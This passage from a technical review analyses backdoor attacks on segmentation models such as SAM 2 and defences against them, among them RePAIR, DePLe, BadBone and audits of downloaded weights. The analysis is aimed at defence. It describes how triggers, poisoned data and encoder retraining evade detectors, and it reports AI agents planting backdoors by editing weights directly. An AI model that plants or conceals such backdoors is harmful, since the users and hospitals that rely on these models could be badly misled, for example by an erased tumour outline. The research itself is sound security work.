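The evidence on SAM 2 is narrow. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested the defences against one trigger, the solid patch, on one dataset and with an empty mask as the target. They acknowledge that fully adapting existing defences was beyond the scope of their work. Zhang, Tian and colleagues did not test any of their six defences on BadSeg-SAM, so their study does not show whether fine-tuning would remove a backdoor introduced into SAM 2 through poisoned data alone.

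None of the tested defences used the prompt, although it gives the defender extra information. BadVSFM succeeded only about half as often with a mask prompt as with a box. A defender could therefore submit the same frame with different prompts for the same object and treat a large disagreement between the resulting masks as a warning. Ordinary errors also cause disagreements, especially with single clicks, so the method would need a comparison with a clean model.

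Neither of the two larger studies tested a SAM-type model on medical images. This matters particularly for fine-tuning as a defence, because hospitals already fine-tune a downloaded model when they adapt it to their own scans. A hospital may use far more data than 15 videos, and its scans may differ much more from the attacker's training images than one part of DAVIS does from another. Either difference could make the backdoor fade faster, unless the hospital retrains only the decoder.

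## Defences built for segmentation and for infected prompts, 2026

Two defences from late 2026 do more than adapt methods made for image classifiers. RePAIR, published in October, corrects the pixels that a backdoored fixed-class model has mislabelled. DePLe, published in November, replaces a learned prompt that may carry a backdoor. Neither team tested its defence on a promptable segmentation model, so whether the ideas carry over to SAM has to be judged by analysis rather than from their results.

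### What survives inside a backdoored model

A fixed-class model has a feature extractor, which describes each part of the image in numbers, and a head, which turns those numbers into labels. Brosch and Maag built RePAIR on the observation that a backdoor can change the head's output much more than the features. When a trigger makes the model label a car as road, the features at that spot may still resemble those of other cars, and a defender can use those features to restore the correct label.

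They describe the attack as a movement of probability. Let p be the class probabilities that the model would give a pixel without the trigger, and q the probabilities with it. If v is the victim class and t the target class, then

q = p + ξ(e_t − e_v),

where e_t is a list with a 1 for class t and 0 for every other class, and e_v is the same for class v. The trigger moves an amount ξ from the victim to the target and leaves the other classes alone. Suppose a pixel has a probability of 0.8 for car, 0.1 for road and 0.1 for everything else. Road overtakes car once ξ exceeds half the gap between them, which is 0.35. With ξ = 0.5, the pixel has 0.3 for car and 0.6 for road.

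Moving the same amount back would undo the attack exactly:

p = q + ξ(e_v − e_t).

The defender knows neither p nor ξ, so RePAIR only approximates this reversal. It identifies which class is losing probability and which class is gaining it, then uses the surviving features to decide where to reverse the shift and by how much.

### How RePAIR corrects the pixels

RePAIR needs the finished model and a pool of unlabelled images, some of which may contain the trigger. It doesn't change the model's weights, and the defender doesn't have to know the trigger, the victim class or the target class.

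RePAIR calculates a typical feature vector for each class from the pixels the model assigns to that class. It can then compare the label suggested by a pixel's features with the label the model's head outputs. On DeepLabV3+, the features from one late layer are enough. On SegFormer, the evidence is spread over several layers, and a small classifier combines it.

RePAIR then checks every ordered pair of classes (342 in Cityscapes) for pixels whose features suggest one class but to which the head assigns the other. An unusually strong and consistent mismatch, such as car features with road labels, points to the backdoor. On SegFormer, RePAIR requires several kinds of evidence to indicate the same pair.

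The repair also needs examples of how the model represents real cars. Since the pool may contain triggered images, RePAIR permanently rejects any image in which the evidence for the victim class has collapsed. If fewer than 24 images remain, or if they cover less than 75% of the classes, RePAIR stays inactive and the model's output doesn't change.

When a new image arrives, RePAIR flags pixels with car features and a road label. It also flags some pixels with less direct signs, such as a much higher probability of road than comparable reference pixels have. It moves the flagged features towards those of similar reference cars and runs the rest of the network again. If road still wins, RePAIR can adjust the two scores directly. With s_v and s_t as the scores for car and road, and m as the lead that car should have, the full correction is

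d = max(0, m − (s_v − s_t)).

The smallest change that produces this lead is to add d/2 to the car score and subtract d/2 from the road score. RePAIR sometimes applies only part of this change. Finally, it cancels any new road labels that the repair caused outside the flagged area.

### What the guarantees require

Let A₀ be the attack success rate (ASR) before the repair and A₁ the rate after it. ASR here is the share of the victim's pixels that receive the target label. Brosch and Maag prove that

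A₁ ≤ A₀ [η + (1 − η)ε] + δ,

where η is the share of attacked pixels that RePAIR fails to flag, ε is the share of flagged ones that keep the target label, and δ is the share of victim pixels that receive the target label only after the repair. If A₀ is 95%, η is 2%, ε is 1% and δ is zero, at most 2.8% of the victim's pixels still have the wrong label.

This inequality would hold for any defence that flags pixels and then repairs them. The bound on η is more informative. If RePAIR has found the correct pair of classes, η can't exceed the share of attacked pixels whose features have lost the evidence of the victim class. The guarantee therefore depends on how often that evidence survives, for which the paper gives no figures.

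Models confuse some classes even without an attack. For the correct pair to be found, the backdoor must therefore add enough evidence for it to outweigh the largest advantage that ordinary confusion gives any other pair, plus the estimation error. This condition is sufficient for a simple score, but Brosch and Maag acknowledge that it doesn't cover their full selection procedure for transformers.

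The same condition suggests a practical limit that the paper doesn't discuss. A well-hidden backdoor causes no mismatch on ordinary images, so RePAIR probably can't find the pair unless the pool contains triggered images. If a hospital has just downloaded a backdoored model and has only its own clean scans, RePAIR might detect nothing. The paper doesn't report what share of the pool contained the trigger.

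On clean images, the share of pixels that RePAIR changes is at most the share it flags plus the share it changes outside the flagged area.

### Results before and after repair

Brosch and Maag tested eight attacks on Cityscapes, each at a 10% poisoning rate. They compared RePAIR with fine-tuning, pruning, anti-backdoor learning and Segment Cleanse, the only earlier defence made for segmentation they cite. The table shows ASR in per cent.

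| Attack | DeepLabV3+, no defence | Segment Cleanse | RePAIR | SegFormer, no defence | Segment Cleanse | RePAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influencer, nearest-neighbour | 88.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 26.4 | 21.1 | 0.0 |
| Influencer, random labelling | 97.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 28.7 | 22.7 | 0.0 |
| ConSeg | 86.2 | 86.2 | 1.5 | 89.2 | 75.5 | 0.5 |
| Object-free | 60.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 45.3 | 37.0 | 0.0 |
| BadSeg, car to road | 95.5 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 87.4 | 80.7 | 0.0 |
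| BadSeg, car to person | 97.0 | 94.2 | 1.0 | 86.2 | 85.3 | 0.0 |
| BadSeg, road to car | 96.9 | 96.9 | 0.5 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 0.0 |
| BadSeg, pavement to road | 96.8 | 37.0 | 7.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 | 0.3 |

Segment Cleanse adapts Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that makes a classifier assign images to a given class. Segment Cleanse looks for such patterns on objects and then retrains the model. In this test it had 1,000 clean images, about a third as many as the Cityscapes training set. On DeepLabV3+ it nearly eliminated four of the five attacks that make the model label cars as road. It had no effect on ConSeg, whose trigger is a natural object such as a motorcycle, perhaps because the search looks for a small artificial pattern.

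Segment Cleanse barely helped on SegFormer. Brosch and Maag retrained only the decoder in this defence, so a backdoor mainly in the encoder could have survived. That would fit the SAM 2 experiments, in which the encoder mattered most, but Brosch and Maag didn't test retraining the whole network.

RePAIR raised DeepLabV3+'s average mean IoU on clean images from 73.3% to 74.5%, but lowered SegFormer's from 75.8% to 72.3%. A SegFormer without any backdoor scored 80.5%.

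The results also don't show whether the repaired pixels get the right label. A car pixel that changes from road to truck no longer counts towards ASR, though the label is still wrong. The paper's score for triggered images doesn't show this either, because it excludes the pixels used to judge the attack. Many of these pixels are probably correct, since RePAIR pushes them towards the victim class. For a driver-assistance system, the most useful figure would be the share of car pixels labelled as car again.

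On PASCAL VOC, all the attacks aimed to make the model label people as background, which is the closest of these tests to erasing a SAM mask. Only two of the five attacks worked well on undefended models. On DeepLabV3+, RePAIR cut ASR from 99.7% to 8.5% for the object-free attack and from 92.1% to 19.7% for BadSeg. On SegFormer, it cut both to 0.5% or less. The result on DeepLabV3+ may be weaker because the background class is so varied, including everything from sky to furniture.

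The other three attacks reached at most 16% on this dataset, although Lan and colleagues had measured 90% for random labelling with less poisoned data. On ADE20K, no attack exceeded 5%, so Brosch and Maag didn't apply RePAIR there. Their versions of the attacks may be weaker than the originals on these two datasets. They also didn't test an attacker who knows about RePAIR and tries to remove the evidence it relies on.

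### Could RePAIR work on SAM?

Nobody has tried this, so the following is analysis. A SAM mask has only two values, so an attack can only change object to background, which erases a mask, or background to object, which adds one. Finding the pair would therefore be much simpler than on Cityscapes.

The reference would be harder to build for SAM. In a fixed-class model, the label "car" always refers to the same kind of object, so its features have a stable average. In SAM, "object" means whatever the user has pointed at, and the image encoder gives an image the same embedding whatever the prompt. An average feature vector for "object" over many images would therefore mean very little.

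A version for SAM would have to build a separate reference for each prompt. For example, it could compare the features inside the user's box with those just outside it, then check whether the mask follows the difference. It could also use the mask decoder layers that the prompt has already affected, though an attacker may have retrained those layers too.

A slightly shrunken mask would be the hardest case for these defences. The wrong pixels would all lie in a thin band along the object's edge, where features are ambiguous and clean models also make most of their mistakes.

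BadVSFM poses a more basic problem. Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained SAM 2's encoder to give every triggered frame nearly the same embedding as one image that the attacker had chosen. If this worked perfectly, the embedding would describe that image and contain nothing about the object in the actual frame. All evidence of the object would then be gone, the theory could no longer limit the share of pixels that RePAIR misses, and with η = 1 the inequality becomes

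A₁ ≤ A₀ + δ,

which guarantees no improvement at all.

Brosch and Maag write that evidence can survive even when a backdoor affects the encoder, but the attacks they tested didn't train the encoder separately to replace its output. Zhang, Tian and colleagues report that their poisoning attack also succeeds on SAM. Such backdoors might leave more of the object in the embedding and suit RePAIR better.

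BadVSFM controls only the encoder's final embedding, so some evidence may survive in earlier layers. RePAIR already combines several layers on SegFormer. The attack might also be detectable because it makes unrelated frames produce almost identical embeddings, which would be very unusual in a clean model. Researchers could test both ideas by measuring how well a simple classifier can still locate the object in triggered frames at each layer of a BadVSFM model.

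### Replacing an infected learned prompt

DePLe defends against a backdoor in a learned prompt. Khan and colleagues developed it to counter BAPLe, the attack on medical classifiers that plants a backdoor in the trained vectors placed before each class name. The defender has the model, the suspect prompt and a small set of clean labelled images, 32 per class in the experiments. The model's weights stay fixed.

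The defender trains a new prompt, φ, and keeps the suspect one, φ′, as a fixed example of what to avoid. The training minimises

L = L_task − L_distance.

L_task is the ordinary classification error on the clean images. For L_distance, the text encoder turns each class name into a vector twice, once with each prompt. If zᵢ is the vector for class i with the new prompt, zᵢ′ the vector with the suspect prompt and c the number of classes, then

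L_distance = (1/c) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ′ − zᵢ‖².

Because of the minus sign, the total falls as the new prompt moves away from the suspect one. All the vectors have length 1, so each squared distance lies between 0 (identical vectors) and 4 (opposite vectors). Training therefore can't lower the total indefinitely by pushing the vectors apart, and the new prompt still has to classify the clean images correctly.

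Khan and colleagues tested DePLe on four models with three datasets each. ASR here is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's class, excluding images that belong to that class. The table gives averages over the three datasets, with the range in the third column.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 99% | 19% (5–33%) | 63% | 67% |
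| BioMedCLIP | 100% | 43% (31–54%) | 62% | 59% |
| PLIP | 97% | 35% (21–47%) | 87% | 90% |
| QuiltNet | 89% | 62% (52–67%) | 87% | 91% |

DePLe weakens the backdoor but usually doesn't remove it. In 4 of the 12 tests, the trigger still worked on more than half of the images. Compared with four methods that alter the image before classification, such as blurring, DePLe still had the lowest ASR in nine tests. On QuiltNet with the DigestPath dataset, strong JPEG compression did better, with an ASR of 60% and an accuracy of 92%, compared with 66% and 91% for DePLe.

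The attack may partly survive because DePLe changes only the text side of the model. The attacker also trained the trigger's noise to shift the image's vector, and the unmodified image encoder still responds to it. Some of the attack's remaining success could therefore come from ordinary adversarial noise, an effect that changing the prompt would not fully remove.

The experiments also lack an obvious comparison. Khan and colleagues report that the gains in accuracy disappear when a defender deletes the suspect prompt and trains a new one on clean labelled images without the distance term, but they do not report the ASR. It is therefore unclear how much of the protection comes from pushing the new prompt away from the old one and how much from discarding the old one. They leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

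DePLe can't be applied to a click or a box in SAM, because a spatial prompt has no trained parameters to infect or retrain. In the attacks on SAM and SAM 2, the backdoor is in the weights or adapters and stays there whatever the user draws. DePLe might help with a learned prompt added to a model such as MedSAM, but its distance term compares class names in a text encoder, and MedSAM has no text encoder. The defender would need a different measure, perhaps the distance between the masks or image embeddings that the two prompts produce.

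### A backdoor that waits for adaptation

A learned prompt can also activate a backdoor that is already in the model. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) plants backdoors in image classifiers that respond only when the victim has adapted the model with a learned prompt and the image contains the trigger. In the main experiments, the prompt is a frame of trained pixels around the image. The victim trains it on clean data, and the attacker does not modify it. To prepare for this, the attacker imitates the victim's adaptation while planting the backdoor.

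On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the trigger fooled a backdoored ResNet50 in 98.7% of cases after adaptation, compared with 12.4% for a clean model adapted in the same way. The backdoored model was also more accurate on the victim's task (91% against 52%) because the attacker had trained it on similar images. A buyer who compared the two would probably choose the backdoored one.

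Without the learned prompt, the backdoored model assigned only 0.10% of triggered images to the attacker's class, the same rate as a clean model. *BadBone* presents this as proof that the backdoor is dormant before adaptation. But in the same test, the clean and backdoored ResNet50 models both misclassified 24.16% of triggered images, even though the backdoored one misclassifies about 28% of ordinary images. Taken literally, these figures mean the trigger made the backdoored model more accurate. They may come from the wrong model, so someone should repeat the test.

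The team also tried six existing defences. Neural Cleanse and ABS, which try to reconstruct a trigger, classified all six backdoored models as clean. A third detector, MNTD, flagged the two models based on one architecture but mostly missed the other four. One of the three removal methods stopped the attack but cut accuracy from 78% to 52%.

Yang, Wen and colleagues state that they ran the three detectors on the adapted model, with the learned prompt in place, so an inactive backdoor can't explain why the detectors failed there. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* nevertheless attributes the failures to the backdoor being inactive during the checks, and the paper's summary gives a similar reason. The results suggest that scanning again after adaptation is necessary but may not be enough.

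The attacker has to know roughly what the victim will use the model for, and the victim has to follow the provider's instructions for matching old classes to new ones. When the attacker prepared with photographs of faces, the trigger still worked on CIFAR-10 in 79% of cases, but accuracy dropped to 11.5%, little better than guessing. Help Net Security reports no known case of the attack in a deployed system. Nobody has tested the method on SAM, where adaptation often means training a new decoder or adapters.

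### Checking downloaded weights

Attackers no longer need to train a model to tamper with it. Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues showed in *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) that AI agents can plant backdoors by editing weights directly. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues argue that organisations should treat weights like software code, auditing them before use and monitoring them for later changes, even in models they developed themselves.

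The simplest check is provenance, or where a file came from and who has changed it. A checksum that matches Meta's shows that nobody has altered a copy of SAM, but not that the original was clean. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how coding agents can be attacked through poisoned datasets as well as poisoned models. A developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned data will publish a backdoored model with a genuine signature.

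File scanners can look for malicious programs hidden in a model file, but not for backdoors in the weights themselves. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), researchers found five malicious language-model files that users had downloaded 2,428 times. Two of the files contained a Windows program hidden after the weights.

Comparing weights with a trusted copy is most useful when the provider states which parts of the model have changed. If the provider of a medical version of SAM says it has a new decoder and the original encoder, every encoder weight should match Meta's. A mismatch would be a clear warning, while a match would rule out the encoder changes that BadVSFM depends on, but not a backdoor in an adapter or the decoder. The comparison is of little use for MedSAM, because legitimate training changed its whole encoder and decoder.

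A buyer can also look for suspicious patterns in a model's weights without a trusted copy. Dabholkar and colleagues gave an AI agent read-only access to the weights, without letting it run the model. The agent identified every backdoored model in the study and raised no false alarms on clean ones. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) also reports that advanced agents can spot abnormal edits. But the first study produced only seven backdoored models, all with concentrated edits that stood out from the surrounding weights. Neither study tested a segmentation model, and BadVSFM changes the encoder through ordinary training, which may spread the changes too widely for such an audit to detect.

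Adapters need their own checks, and CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* describes a two-stage method for detecting backdoors in models adapted with LoRA, a common type of adapter, before deployment. Compressing a model is not a substitute for inspecting it. Dabholkar and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of six of their backdoored models to two levels. The backdoor survived in 3 of the 12 cases, and in most of the others the model also stopped working properly on clean images.

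Testing after adaptation covers the system that people will use. It can reveal poor clean performance, as with BadVSFM and click prompts, or a trigger that also occurs naturally, such as a black border. It can't reveal a rare trigger that is missing from the test images, even if a hospital tests 10,000 ordinary scans.

For SAM, a hospital could continue the comparison during use by running the adapted model and a genuine copy of SAM on the same image with the same box. A person would check the image whenever one model outlines an object and the other returns an empty mask. The trigger shouldn't affect the genuine copy, so this could catch an erased tumour even if nobody knew the trigger. It would also raise false alarms where the adapted model is better, and it would probably miss a tumour outline that is 2 mm too small. No published study has tested this method.
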